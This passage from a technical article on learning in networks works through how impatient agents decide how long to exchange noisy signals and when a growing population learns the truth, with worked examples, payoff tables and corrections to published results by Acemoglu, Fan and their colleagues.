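The results are the same whether or not a pair may talk more than once. It takes about n ln n random calls before any agent holds everything. The others still lack something then, so each must take part in at least one more call, and including everyone takes another ½ n ln n random calls. For 100 agents the total, 1.5 n ln n, is about 690 calls, or 3.5 times the planned minimum, although this formula omits a smaller term that still matters at this size.

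If calls can only follow the links of a network, its shape matters again. On a ring of 100 agents, the holders of a signal form an unbroken arc, and only the two links at its ends can extend it. If each call uses a random link, each new agent takes 50 calls on average to reach, so the signal needs an average of 99 × 50 = 4,950 calls to reach everyone. Alistarh, Rybicki and Voitovych (2022) prove in *Near-Optimal Leader Election in Population Protocols on Graphs* that, when the number of links per agent stays below a fixed limit, the expected number of calls grows in proportion to n times the larger of D and ln n, where n is the number of agents and D is the network's diameter.

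A bottleneck can cause long delays even when the diameter is small. If 100 agents form two cliques of 50 joined by one link, the diameter is 3, but if each call uses a link chosen uniformly at random, it takes 2,451 calls on average to use the joining link once.

Random timing is sometimes faster than regular rounds. *On the push&pull protocol for rumour spreading* (Acan, Collevecchio and colleagues, 2014) compares the two for a single signal when each agent calls one random neighbour at a time, either all together in rounds or independently, on average once per unit of time. Rounds are faster on a star. The signal reaches everyone in two rounds because every outer agent calls the hub in each, whereas with independent timing the slowest caller delays the end until about ln n, or 4.6 for 100 agents. On a long row of agents, a given link carries a call in three rounds out of four, so a signal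 needs 4/3 rounds per link on average, compared with one unit of time under independent timing. The advantage of independent timing is much larger on a chain of clusters with many parallel routes through each, because the signal can take whichever route is quickest.

### One fact or many signals

One signal takes as long to reach everyone as a piece of news does. In *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents*, Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2016) distinguish diffusion models from aggregation models. Diffusion models describe how information spreads to everyone else from a few people, who usually all know the same thing. Aggregation models describe how signals combine when, typically, everyone starts with a different one.

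If one surveyor learned the lake's exact depth from the engineer who built it, the others would each need to hear it only once. Each new noisy reading, by contrast, improves the estimate. When an exact fact reaches only half of a group, that half knows the answer and the rest have learned nothing. If half of 100 noisy signals reach everyone, every agent is right about 85% of the time, compared with 96% for an estimate that pools all 100.

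Aggregation takes few calls when each call can be any length. Telling one fact to 99 other people takes 99 calls, and telling all 100 signals to everyone takes only 196, because one call can carry many signals. For some questions, aggregation can't be faster than diffusion even when agents need only a summary. *Space-efficient population protocols for exact majority on general graphs* (2025) gives a lower bound for agents who start with yes-or-no votes and want to find the majority, on networks where everyone has the same number of links. However much the agents can remember, the expected number of random calls in the worst case is at least of the order of n times the larger of D and ln n. One signal needs the same order of calls to cross a ring or a grid.

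Real situations often combine the two processes. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of the 2007–2008 financial crisis, when most investors had to hear of subprime lending before they could start comparing opinions about it. In their model, only a few "seeds" receive signals, and everyone else has no opinion until a neighbour supplies one. People then average their neighbours' opinions, which can lose information that tagged signals would preserve. Each seed's opinion first spreads to the people nearest to that seed, so a seed that reaches more people this way has more influence on the final opinion. In one small example, seeds with signals 1 and 3 lead the group to 17/9 rather than their average, 2. In the paper's simulations on 75 real village networks, the average loss of information was 21.6%, and a quarter of the villages lost about a third or more. The position of the first people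 to know something can therefore matter as well as their number.

### What full relaying assumes

The counts in this section are upper limits on what agents can hold after a given number of rounds. They assume that agents lose nothing by waiting, so nobody stops early as the impatient surveyors did. They also assume honest agents, accurate tags and messages of unlimited length. In the last calls of a schedule for 100 agents, one person may have to recite 100 readings and their owners' names.

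Fan and colleagues conclude that the network alone can't determine whether a group learns. On the same network, agents with more precise readings or a different payoff constant may choose to stop after a different number of rounds.

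## When agents choose how long to listen

Full relaying assumes that nobody stops listening early. When delay lowers their payoffs, people do stop early, which can cut others off from signals that would have passed through them. Acemoglu and colleagues model these decisions as an *information exchange game*, and Fan and colleagues simplify it. The example of the impatient surveyors uses the simplified version.

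### The rules and the payoff

Communication rounds follow a Poisson process with an average of λ rounds per unit of time, so the chance of a round in the next minute doesn't depend on when the last one took place. After any round, an agent may stop and make its estimate, which is final. As in the surveyors' case, agents who have stopped still relay the signals they hold but take in no new ones. Every agent knows the network, the precisions and λ.

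Acemoglu and colleagues have in mind consumers choosing among new products. Someone who has just bought a phone has little reason to keep collecting opinions about phones, but can still tell friends what others said. They also consider agents who fall silent once they have decided. The results are essentially the same if neighbours can see the decision. If they can't, there are additional equilibria in which several agents decide at the same time because each expects the others to do so.

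An agent who makes the estimate x at time t receives

e^(−rt) (ψ − (x − θ)²),

where r is the rate at which payoffs lose value. To find the average cost of waiting for one round, we average the discount over all the times at which the round might arrive:

γ = ∫₀^∞ λe^(−λt) e^(−rt) dt = λ/(λ + r).

The gaps between rounds are independent and follow the same distribution, so waiting for l rounds multiplies the payoff by γ^l on average. The best estimate from k signals has an expected squared error of 1/(ρ + τk). Since the timing of the rounds has nothing to do with the signals, the two averages multiply, and

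expected payoff = γ^l (ψ − 1/(ρ + τk)).

Here k depends on the agent's own l, the network and everyone else's choices. If rounds come once a day on average, an agent's payoff loses half its value in about six days when γ = 0.9 and in about 17 hours when γ = 0.5.

Agents can choose their number of rounds at the start, because nothing they learn later gives them a reason to change it. The values of the signals don't affect the expected error, and the network and the other agents' choices determine how many signals arrive in each round. The time since the last round doesn't affect the expected wait for the next one. Agents also gain nothing by stopping between rounds, since stopping right after the earlier round gives the same accuracy sooner.

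### When another round is worth the wait

Suppose an agent holds k signals and one more round would raise the number to k′. Waiting for that round pays if

γ [1/(ρ + τk) − 1/(ρ + τk′)] > (1 − γ) [ψ − 1/(ρ + τk)].

The left side is the discounted reduction in squared error, and the right side is the part of the present payoff lost to delay. As signals accumulate, the possible reduction shrinks and the present payoff grows. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that each agent therefore stops once it holds enough signals, with a threshold that depends on the round, the agent's place in the network and the other agents' choices.

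An agent also stops once its squared error falls to (1 − γ)ψ or below, regardless of what information might still arrive, because even perfect knowledge of the state one round later would be worth only γψ now.

In the surveyors' network, with ψ = 1 and both precisions at 0.5, agent 3 waits one round whatever γ is, because it would earn nothing by stopping at once. Agent 1 then earns 0.5γ from three signals after one round, or 0.6γ² from four signals after two. Waiting for the second round is better only if γ exceeds 5/6, that is, if rounds arrive more than five times as fast as payoffs decay. Agent 1 therefore waited for all four signals at γ = 0.9 but stopped with three at γ = 0.5. The fewest signals at which it would stop even if the next round were certain to reveal the true depth is three at γ = 0.5 and 19 at γ = 0.9.

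Impatience can also stop an agent from getting signals it would be willing to wait for. Fan and colleagues describe a network of 201 agents in three layers. The top agent hears from 100 agents in the middle layer, each of whom hears from a different agent in the bottom layer. The signals are weak, with ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.003, and the other parameters are γ = 0.95 and ψ = 10. The expected payoffs are as follows.

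| Agent | Choice | Signals held | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | Stop at once | 1 | 5.07 |
| Middle | Wait one round | 2 | 4.89 |
| Top | Wait one round | 101 | 7.61 |
| Top | Wait two rounds, if the middle layer stops at once | 101 | 7.23 |
| Top | Wait two rounds, if the middle layer waits one | 201 | 7.90 |

A middle agent gains too little from one extra weak signal to justify the delay, so the whole middle layer stops immediately. The bottom layer's signals then never reach the top agent, which stops after one round with 101 signals, although it would have been willing to wait for all 201.

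### Why waiting encourages waiting

When more agents wait, more signals are still to come, which gives the others a stronger reason to wait. Economists call this *strategic complementarity*. In this game it means that an agent's gain from waiting longer, for example two rounds instead of one, never shrinks when other agents also wait longer.

The property is easiest to check on networks where no signal has to travel more than two links, such as the two above. In the first round, an agent receives its neighbours' own signals, which they send even if they have stopped. Only what it receives in the second round depends on how long others wait, because neighbours can relay only what they stayed to hear. When others wait longer, the payoff from two rounds therefore rises, and the payoffs from one round and from none don't change.

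Complementarity guarantees an equilibrium, and a simple procedure finds one. Everyone starts by waiting for as long as anything could reach them, and each agent then cuts back to its best choice, taking the longer one if two are equally good. When some agents cut back, the others have less reason to wait, so they may cut back too, but nobody wants to wait longer. The number of rounds can't fall below zero, so the process ends, and it ends at an equilibrium because nobody wants to change. In the surveyors' network with γ = 0.5, the process takes one step, in which agent 1 cuts back from two rounds to one.

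One can also start with every agent stopping immediately and let agents lengthen their waits. Games with this kind of complementarity are called *supermodular*, and *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024) explains that they always have a largest and a smallest equilibrium. Here the downward procedure leads to the equilibrium with the longest waits, and the upward procedure leads to the one with the shortest. If the two coincide, there is only one equilibrium.

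They can differ. Suppose ten agents each have two-way links to three others, and everyone is within two links of everyone else (the Petersen graph). An agent can hold 4 signals after one round and 10 after two. Let ρ = 1, τ = 0.02, ψ = 2 and γ = 0.94.

- If the other nine stop at once, an agent earns 1.020 by stopping too and 1.010 by waiting one round. A second round would bring nothing new, so the agent stops.
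- If the other nine wait two rounds, an agent earns 1.031 by doing the same, which is more than it could earn by stopping earlier.

Both outcomes are equilibria. The first round brings too few signals to be worth waiting for on its own, but agents will wait through it to reach the second, which brings many more, if they expect the others to stay. All ten agents are better off in the equilibrium with more waiting. The same holds in general, because an agent has at least as many signals at any given round when others wait longer. But no agent can move the group to the better equilibrium alone. Under Fan and colleagues' cautious definition of learning, the group would have to meet the standard even in the equilibrium where nobody listens.

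### When waiting has the opposite effect

Fan and colleagues state the complementarity property for every network, and their proof that an equilibrium exists relies on it. But the property can fail when signals travel three links or more. In one of Acemoglu and colleagues' examples, a few well-placed agents wait a round and pass on what they hear, and the many agents who listen to them stop a round sooner than they otherwise would.

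As a numerical example, suppose agent F hears from A and P. A hears from nine other agents, P hears from Q, and Q hears from a hundred. With ρ = τ = ψ = 1 and γ = 0.9, P and Q choose to wait long enough to relay the hundred signals.

| Rounds F waits | F's signals if A stops at once | F's payoff | F's signals if A waits one round | F's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.675 | 3 | 0.675 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.648 | 13 | 0.752 |
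| 3 | 104 | 0.722 | 113 | 0.723 |

If A stops at once, F waits for the third round and ends with 104 signals. If A waits, F already has 13 signals after two rounds and stops there. A's extra listening raises F's payoff but makes its estimate worse, increasing its expected squared error from 0.0095 to 0.071.

The existence proof does not cover networks like this one, so we have to look for equilibria directly. This network has an equilibrium in which A waits one round and F waits two. Nash's theorem guarantees that every such game has an equilibrium if agents may choose their number of rounds at random.

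### A cap on the number of rounds

Agents with a positive payoff from stopping immediately will wait only a limited number of rounds, however large the network is. Fan and colleagues derive the limit as follows.

1. An agent who stops at once has one signal and earns ψ − 1/(ρ + τ).
2. An agent who waits l rounds earns less than γ^l ψ, because even unlimited evidence can't reduce the error below zero.
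3. Waiting l rounds can therefore be best only if γ^l ψ > ψ − 1/(ρ + τ).

Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln γ is negative, gives

l < ln[1 − 1/((ρ + τ)ψ)] / ln γ.

The population size n does not appear in this bound. With the parameters of the 201-agent network, the bound is 13.2, so no agent would wait more than 13 rounds, even in a population of a billion.

The cap requires (ρ + τ)ψ > 1. Otherwise, an agent with only its own signal earns nothing or takes a loss by stopping, and waiting shrinks any loss through discounting. If ψ is zero or negative, the payoff is negative however much an agent knows, so everyone waits as long as possible. Acemoglu and colleagues exclude these cases by assuming the inequality holds. In the surveyors' network, (ρ + τ)ψ = 1, so agent 3 was willing to wait at any γ.

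### Four networks with impatient agents

With ρ = τ = ψ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the cap is six rounds. On a ring, an agent can hold at most 13 signals after six rounds, far short of the 53 that a group needs for learning with ε = 0.2, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Agents stop much earlier than the cap. The table shows the equilibrium outcomes for the four 100-agent networks compared in the previous section.

| Network | Rounds agents choose | Signals each holds | Chance of being right | Chance under full relaying |
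|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1 or 2 | 3 or 5 | 31% or 38% | 96% |
| Grid | 2 | 13 | 55% | 96% |
| Star | 2 (hub: 1) | 100 | 96% | 96% |
| Complete | 1 | 100 | 96% | 96% |

On the ring, one round and two rounds give the same payoff, so any mixture of the two is an equilibrium. On the grid, a third round would add 12 signals to the 13 an agent already has, but it would lower the payoff from 0.752 to 0.701. The star and the complete network meet the learning standard, but the ring and the grid do not.

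With γ = 0.5, nobody listens on any of the four networks. Stopping at once yields a payoff of 0.5. Waiting one round yields at most half of ψ, which is also 0.5, and only if the agent's estimate is perfect. Even in the complete network, where one round would bring 99 new signals, everyone acts on their own signal and is right 22% of the time.

A model that used only the graph would get these results wrong. It would predict that all four groups reach the pooled estimate and differ only in how long they take. It would give the top agent in the 201-agent network 201 signals instead of 101, and agent 1 in the surveyors' network four signals at every γ. It would also rank the complete network above 100 isolated agents, although the two do equally well at γ = 0.5. Fan and colleagues see this sensitivity to the parameters as the main obstacle to a general answer about which network shapes help a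 group learn.

### Patience, stakes and better instruments

In the 2012 version of Fan and colleagues' paper, the number of signals agents hold when they stop rises if rounds arrive faster or payoffs decay more slowly, since both raise γ. It falls if the prior is more precise, because agents then have less to learn.

As long as payoffs are positive, a larger payoff constant ψ makes agents stop sooner because they lose more by waiting for a better estimate. In the surveyors' network with γ = 0.9, agent 1 waits for all four signals if ψ is below 1.4, stops with three if ψ is between 1.4 and 5.5, and relies on its own signal alone if ψ is higher.

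More precise private signals have an ambiguous effect on how long agents listen. An agent whose own signal is more precise has less need of other people's signals, but those signals are also more precise. Both effects appear in the case of an agent who can hear only from its nine neighbours, with ρ = 1, ψ = 2 and γ = 0.9.

| Precision of each signal (τ) | Payoff from stopping at once | Payoff from waiting one round | Signals the agent ends with | Expected squared error |
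|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.010 | 0.982 | 1 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 1.091 | 1.350 | 10 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1.500 | 1.718 | 10 | 0.091 |
| 5 | 1.833 | 1.782 | 1 | 0.167 |

The agent waits for more signals only when their quality is intermediate, because ten very poor signals are hardly better than one, and one very good signal is enough. If every instrument improves from a precision of 1 to a precision of 5, the agent's final estimate becomes less accurate because the agent stops listening. Its payoff still rises, since it acts sooner. Fan and colleagues compare this ambiguous effect of better signals on accuracy to the Hirshleifer effect, the finding that more information can leave people worse off, but note that the mechanism is different.

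They also suggest, without a derivation, that the incentive to stop early dominates when the prior is precise and the incentive to wait dominates when it is vague. In this example the reverse is true. Better signals make waiting more attractive only when τ is below 2ρ/7, a range that widens as the prior becomes more precise. With no prior information (ρ = 0), better signals always make the agent more willing to stop.

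### The paths that agents close

When agents decide how long to listen, they consider only their own payoffs. Acemoglu and colleagues compare the result with the choices of a planner who maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs. The planner can set the number of rounds for each agent, but cannot hand out signals and must use the same network.

A planner deciding when an agent may stop listening applies the agent's own rule but also counts the total that everyone else would gain if the agent waited. An agent helps others by sending its own signal and by keeping paths open between parts of the network. It sends its signal whatever it decides, but when it stops listening, it closes the paths that run through it.

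Some closed paths do not hurt the group overall. In the 201-agent network, the top agent would gain 0.29 if the middle layer waited, but the 100 middle agents would each lose about 0.19, or 18.6 in total, so the planner would let them stop.

The balance changes when one agent relays to many. Suppose that a relay R hears from five agents, a second relay Q hears from 47, and 1,000 listeners hear from both R and Q. Let ρ = 1, τ = 0.1, ψ = 2 and γ = 0.8. R's payoff is 1.100 if it waits one round and 1.091 if it stops at once, so it waits. Q also waits. The listeners wait two rounds and end with 55 signals each.

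Now suppose that everyone also sees one public signal, as precise as a private one, before the first round. R knows more at the start, so it earns 1.167 by stopping at once and 1.129 by waiting. It therefore stops, and the five signals behind it never reach the listeners. R gains 0.037 by stopping, while each listener loses 0.008, or about 8 in total for all 1,000. A planner would make R wait, but R has no reason to consider the listeners.

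The free public signal also lowers the sum of payoffs by about 2.4. Each listener has 50 private signals and one public one instead of 55 private ones, and its payoff falls from 1.182 to 1.175. The listeners lose a total of 6.5, while the relays and the 52 agents behind them gain 4.0 because they start with better information.

Acemoglu and colleagues report this as a general possibility. Public signals make agents act earlier and share less, and in some cases they strictly reduce total welfare. Their example is a film critic's website, a good but imperfect source that lets people form an opinion quickly and so discourages them from exchanging opinions with each other. In Duffie and colleagues' model of random meetings, where agents choose how hard to search for others, public signals also reduced information sharing and, in some cases, welfare. A tax-funded search subsidy improved sharing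 and, in some cases, welfare.

In large populations, the loss depends on the network. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the average loss per agent does not vanish as the population grows if a fixed share of agents decide after receiving few signals and would have received enough additional ones had a neighbour waited one more round. The average loss does shrink to zero in every equilibrium if nearly all agents would collect ever more signals when nobody else stopped early.

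## How learning improves as the population grows

A larger group has more signals in total, but impatient agents may decide before the extra signals reach them. Whether a population learns more reliably as it grows therefore depends on how many more signals its members have when they decide.

### The learning rate

Fan and colleagues keep ε and η fixed and assume that no link disappears as new agents join. The fastest possible learning rate δₙ is then the actual probability of failure, P(W ≥ η), at population size n, and perfect learning occurs if δₙ tends to zero. This probability is hard to calculate for most networks.

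The sufficient condition gives a rate that is easier to find. Let Aₙ be the average probability that an agent in the network of size n is right. Since learning is certain when Aₙ ≥ 1 − ηδ, one can take

δₙ = (1 − Aₙ)/η

and perfect learning occurs if this tends to zero. The two tolerances can be traded against each other. If Aₙ = 0.999, the probability that 10% or more of the agents are wrong is at most 1%, and the probability that 1% or more are wrong is at most 10%.

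### Isolated agents

An isolated agent has only one signal however large the population is, so Aₙ does not change as n grows. By the necessary condition, perfect learning is impossible if Aₙ stays below 1 − η. With ρ = τ = 1 and ε = 0.2, an isolated agent is right 22% of the time, below the 90% required when η = 0.1.

Fan and colleagues conclude that isolated populations fail "in fairly general circumstances". In fact, such populations always fail when the agents share a prior with ρ above zero, even if their instruments are good. In a large population, the share of agents who are wrong settles at a value that depends on the true state. Every agent's estimate leans towards the prior mean, so nearly all of them are wrong if the true state is far enough from that mean. The probability of such a state does not depend on n.

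For example, suppose ρ = 1 and τ = 70. An isolated agent is wrong 9.2% of the time, which is within the tolerance of 10%. But more than 10% of a large population is wrong whenever the state lies more than 2.1 prior standard deviations from the prior mean. This happens 3.4% of the time, so the probability of failure approaches 3.4% as the population grows. Without a prior (ρ = 0), the share of wrong agents would be about 9.4% for every state, and the same isolated agents would achieve perfect learning.

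### The complete network

In a complete network whose members wait one round, everyone is right or wrong together, so the group fails with probability

1 − erf(ε√((ρ + τn)/2)).

For large x, 1 − erf(x) is close to e^(−x²)/(x√π). Here x² = ε²(ρ + τn)/2, so the probability of failure shrinks like exp(−ε²τn/2), apart from a factor of 1/√n.

Fan and colleagues report a slower rate, exp(−ε²τn/5), because they use the bound 1 − erf(x) < e^(−x²/2)/(x√(2π)) and then simplify the result further. The bound is correct, but its exponent is only half the true one. The table compares the figures for ρ = τ = 1, ε = 0.2 and η = 0.1.

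| Population | Actual probability of failure | Guarantee from the sufficient condition | Guarantee after Fan and colleagues' bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4% | 44% | none (above 100%) |
| 200 | 0.46% | 4.6% | 27% |
| 500 | 8 in a million | 8 in 100,000 | 0.84% |
| 1,000 | 2.5 in 10 billion | 2.5 in a billion | 4 in 100,000 |

In large populations, the actual probability falls tenfold for every 115 extra agents. At the rate exp(−ε²τn/5), it would take 288.

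No network can have a larger exponent than the complete network. The average error of all n signals exceeds ε with probability of order exp(−ε²τn/2). When it does, nearly all agents who hold many of these signals are wrong, whichever signals they hold.

### When everyone holds at least f(n) signals

The same calculation works for any network in which every agent decides with at least f(n) signals. If f(n) grows without limit, perfect learning occurs, and δₙ can shrink like exp(−ε²τf(n)/2). Fan and colleagues again have 5 instead of 2 in the denominator.

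The next table shows how much the growth of f(n) matters. Its last two columns use the thresholds of 53 and 196 signals per agent found earlier for ρ = τ = 1, ε = 0.2, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Signals each agent holds | Order of δₙ | Population below which learning is impossible | Population at which learning is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | exp(−ε²τn/2) | 53 | 196 |
| n/100 | exp(−ε²τn/200) | 5,300 | 19,600 |
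| √n | exp(−ε²τ√n/2) | 2,809 | 38,416 |
| log₂ n | n^(−0.72ε²τ) | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 10⁵⁹ |

An agent who hears from only 1% of the population can thus do very well. In the 2012 version, Fan and colleagues give the example of dispersed social groups whose members are closely connected. A population of 100 equal cliques does better than the table guarantees, because it fails only if ten nearly independent cliques are wrong at once. Its probability of failure therefore shrinks like exp(−10ε²τn/200), where the exponent is ten times the one in the table.

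An agent who holds log₂ n signals also learns in the limit, but no real population is large enough for this to matter.

### Why somebody must have many links

If every agent hears directly from at most d others and waits at most L rounds, each can hold at most 1 + d + d² + … + d^L signals. As the previous section explained, impatient agents with (ρ + τ)ψ > 1 never wait beyond a limit that does not depend on population size. If d also has such a limit, the number of signals per agent stays bounded as the population grows.

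Perfect learning is then impossible for any ε and any η below 1, for the same reason as with isolated agents. An agent with K signals puts weight ρ/(ρ + τK) on the prior. If the state is far enough from the prior mean, nearly everyone is wrong, and such states are no less likely in a larger population.

The failure can be much worse than this argument requires. On the grid from the previous section, agents with γ = 0.9 stop with 13 signals, even if the grid has a billion agents. An agent is then wrong 44% of the time, even when the prior mean is exactly right. In a small group, luck may occasionally keep the share of wrong agents below 10%, but as the grid grows, luck averages out and the probability of failure tends to one.

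Impatient agents can therefore achieve perfect learning only if some agents hear directly from ever more others as the population grows.

### The share of agents with few signals

Acemoglu and colleagues turn this observation into a condition on the whole network. For each number k, they take the agents who would decide with at most k signals if nobody else ever stopped early. Let vₖ(n) be their share of the population. Perfect asymptotic learning occurs in every equilibrium if

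lim (k → ∞) lim (n → ∞) vₖ(n) = 0.

Since vₖ(n) never decreases as k grows, this means that the share of agents with at most k signals tends to zero for every k.

The condition assumes that nobody else stops early, but in equilibrium people do, so the shares don't describe what agents hold in equilibrium. If they did, the proof would be short. Even if everyone with at most k signals were wrong, the average share of wrong agents would be at most vₖ(n) + 1 − erf(ε√((ρ + τk)/2)). A large k makes the last two terms nearly cancel, and a large n then makes vₖ(n) small. The proof needs further steps to account for early stopping.

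1. Agents wait a limited number of rounds. An agent who can collect ever more signals in that time must be near a hub, an agent who hears from ever more others.
2. The hub receives its neighbours' own signals in the first round, even from neighbours who have stopped.
3. Suppose agent i would wait for the hub's signals, and agent j is on the shortest path from the hub to i, m links from i. Agent j receives the hub's signals m rounds earlier than i. Whatever else j could learn in the meantime would also reach i within m more rounds. If i prefers to wait for the hub, then so does j.
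4. Everyone on the path therefore waits long enough to relay the hub's signals, in every equilibrium.

Perfect asymptotic learning is stricter than perfect learning with a fixed η because it must hold for every tolerance. Suppose 5% of agents never hear from anybody and the rest form a clique. The isolated agents alone can't make 10% of the population wrong, so the group achieves perfect learning with η = 0.1. It does not achieve it with η = 0.01, so it falls short of perfect asymptotic learning.

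Counting badly informed agents separately also gives better rates than the average Aₙ. If a share ζ of agents is badly informed and everyone else holds at least k signals, the argument of Acemoglu and colleagues bounds the probability of failure by

(1 − ζ) [1 − erf(ε√((ρ + τk)/2))] / (η − ζ)

provided ζ is below η. Take a clique of 990 agents and ten isolated ones, with ρ = τ = 1, ε = 0.2 and η = 0.1. The bound based on Aₙ is 7.8%, nearly all of it due to the ten isolated agents. The separate count gives about 3 in a billion.

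### Mavens and connectors

Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hub: *mavens*, whose in-degree grows without limit as the population grows, so that they collect many signals, and *connectors*, whose out-degree does, so that they spread their information widely. The centre of a star network is both a maven and a connector.

Perfect learning requires nearly everyone to be close enough to a maven to find its signals worth waiting for, and how close that is depends on patience. Suppose one hub hears from everybody and sends to the first agent in each of many rows of ten, and signals then pass one way down the row from each agent to the next. Let ρ = τ = ψ = 1 and γ = 0.9. An agent far down the row gains one signal per round and earns 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583 by stopping after zero, one, two and three rounds. The third agent in a row gets the hub's collection after four rounds, when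 it is worth almost 0.656, so it waits. The fourth would get it after five rounds, when it is worth at most 0.590, so it stops after two rounds with three signals. The last seven agents in each row therefore never benefit from the hub, however many signals it collects. If agents are more patient, with γ = 0.98, all ten wait and perfect learning occurs.

In their corollary on mavens, Acemoglu and colleagues treat an agent as close enough to a maven if its distance is at most the number of rounds it would wait. The agent needs to wait one round longer than that, because a maven at distance 1 sends only its own signal in the first round and passes on the signals it has collected in the second. Suppose the population consists of cliques of 100, and a maven has two-way links to everyone. With the parameters above, an agent holds 101 signals after one round and earns 0.891 by stopping, but at most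 0.81 by waiting for a second round. Every agent except the maven therefore stops after one round with 101 signals, whatever the population size. These agents meet the corollary's condition because they are at distance 1 from the maven, but about 4% of agents are wrong on average, even in a population of a billion. The main condition on vₖ(n) gives the right answer here, since every agent but the maven holds at most 101 signals.

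If mavens are a vanishing share of the population and each sends to only a limited number of agents, learning also requires a connector near a maven. Acemoglu and colleagues compare mavens to journalists and connectors to the news website that publishes their work. A separate connector delays the information by a round. Suppose all surveyors report to a coordinator, who passes the readings to a transmitter, which broadcasts them to everyone. The readings reach the surveyors after three rounds. With ρ = τ = ψ = 1 and γ = 0.8, waiting for them is worth at most 0.512, but a surveyor who stops after one round with two signals earns 0.533, so nobody waits. If the coordinator broadcast the readings directly, they would arrive after two rounds and be worth nearly 0.64, so everybody would wait.

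### Leading agents

Perfect asymptotic learning can occur even if the condition on vₖ(n) fails, because the condition rests on the assumption that other agents keep listening. Acemoglu and colleagues call a set of agents *leading agents* if they hold few signals, make up a vanishing share of the population and send directly to a share that does not vanish. The condition is both necessary and sufficient when there are no leading agents. Otherwise, their decisions may determine whether everyone else learns, and the result can differ between equilibria of the same network.

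In a numerical example, each of n followers hears from the same 28 relays, and each relay hears from three sources of its own. The followers also hear from agent P, who hears from agent Q, who hears from all the followers. Let ρ = 1, τ = 0.05 and ψ = 2. A follower receives the relays' own signals after one round, their sources' signals after two rounds if the relays have listened, and every follower's signal after three rounds, through Q and P. The payoffs in the table are for very large n.

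| | γ = 0.896 | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What relays do | stop at once | wait one round | wait one round |
| Follower's payoff after one round | 1.434 (30 signals) | 1.440 (30) | 1.488 (30) |
| After two rounds | 1.291 (31 signals) | 1.500 (115) | 1.602 (115) |
| After three rounds | 1.439 (all) | 1.458 (all) | 1.609 (all) |
| Signals followers end with | all | 115 | all |

At γ = 0.896, a relay earns 1.048 by stopping and 1.045 by waiting, so it stops. The followers then get too little information in the second round to stop, so they wait for the third and learn from everyone. If the relays had waited, the followers would have stopped with 115 signals. The condition on vₖ(n) therefore fails, even though perfect learning occurs.

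At γ = 0.90, the relays find it just worthwhile to listen. Because of their 84 extra signals, all the followers stop a round earlier, and each follower is right only about 40% of the time, however large n is. Acemoglu and colleagues remark that if learning occurs at one discount rate, some equilibrium also achieves it when agents are more patient. This network is an exception, because learning occurs at γ = 0.896, fails at 0.90 and occurs again at 0.93.

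### Random networks

Few real networks are designed, so it matters whether networks that form at random contain suitable hubs. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that *hierarchical* networks do. In these networks, agents arrive one at a time. The n-th arrival starts a new layer with probability 1/n^(1+ζ), where ζ is above zero, and otherwise joins the newest layer. Agents have fewer than one link on average to others in their own layer. Everyone below the top layer also has a two-way link to at least one randomly chosen agent in the layers above.

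The probability of a new layer shrinks fast enough that the number of layers is finite. Once the last layer has begun, every newcomer links to one of a fixed set of agents above it. Each of these agents keeps gaining links, and nearly everyone is one link away from a hub.

Under the theorem, the probability of perfect asymptotic learning can be made as close to one as desired if ζ is small enough and agents are patient enough. ζ must be small because layers may fail to form. With ζ = 1, there is a 50% chance that no second layer ever appears, which leaves the sparsely linked top layer as the whole population. However, a tiny share of agents have so many links within their own layer that they stop after one round, as the members of the cliques of 100 did. For any given discount rate, this share does not fall to zero.

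Acemoglu and colleagues also state without proof that two popular models do not produce asymptotic learning. In an *Erdős–Rényi network*, every pair of agents is linked with the same probability. Here that probability shrinks as n grows, so that the average number of links per agent, c, stays fixed. A share e^(−c) of the agents then has no links (5% if c = 3), and most of the others can reach only a limited number of agents in a limited number of rounds. If the probability instead stayed fixed at p, each agent would have about pn neighbours, and one round would be enough for fast learning.

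In a *preferential attachment network*, each newcomer links to m existing agents and is more likely to choose those who already have many links. When the n-th agent arrives, an agent with d links gains d/(2n) links on average. Its number of links therefore grows like √n, and the i-th agent to arrive has about m√(n/i), so early arrivals become very well connected. Three quarters of agents have an expected number of links below 2m. As n grows, the chance that a newcomer picks an agent with more than, say, 1,000 links approaches a small constant. A typical agent is thus too far from the largest hubs to wait for their signals.

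### Agents who are informed eventually

Fan and colleagues also state that perfect learning occurs if the share of agents who are informed, in either of two senses, tends to one. An agent is *equilibrium informed* if the number of signals it holds when it decides grows without limit as the population grows. An agent is *socially informed* if the number of others within some fixed distance grows without limit and, supposing nobody else stops, it would rather wait for their signals than stop earlier. The second condition would be especially useful because one can check it without solving for an equilibrium.

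Both statements are false. Suppose each agent j sends to every agent numbered j/2 or lower. Agent 10 hears from nobody until the population reaches 20, from 81 agents when it is 100, and from 981 when it is 1,000. As the population grows, every agent eventually hears from others, and no link disappears. With ρ = τ = ψ = 1 and γ = 0.9, each agent waits a round once it has somebody to hear from, and the number of signals it ends up with keeps growing with the population. Every agent is therefore informed in both senses, and the share of informed agents is 100% at every n.

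Agents numbered above n/2 hear from nobody, so half the agents have only their own signals, however large the population is. Even if all the other agents were always right, an average of 61% of agents would be right. By the necessary condition, the group fails at least 32% of the time, and in a large population it almost always fails.

The definitions describe each agent in the long run, but learning depends on what agents hold at a given population size, so the share of well-informed agents must be counted separately at each n. The condition on vₖ(n) does this, and it correctly fails here because half the agents hold at most one signal at every n. Acemoglu and colleagues' corollary on mavens has the same fault as the conditions on informed agents, since every agent in this example is a maven. The example does not affect a more general lemma in Fan and colleagues' supplement, which counts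 agents at each n.

The problem also arises under preferential attachment, so it is not limited to contrived cases. Each agent's number of links grows without limit in this network, so with the same parameters every agent is socially informed and the second condition would imply perfect learning. But Fan and colleagues themselves list this network among those without the necessary hubs.

### Binary trees

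Companies and armies often pass information along a hierarchy. Fan and colleagues model this with a binary tree, which they call a binomial tree. One agent is at the top, and every agent except those in the bottom layer has two agents directly below it. A tree with m layers has n = 2^m − 1 agents, and just over half are in the bottom layer. Information flows either down the tree or up it, but not both.

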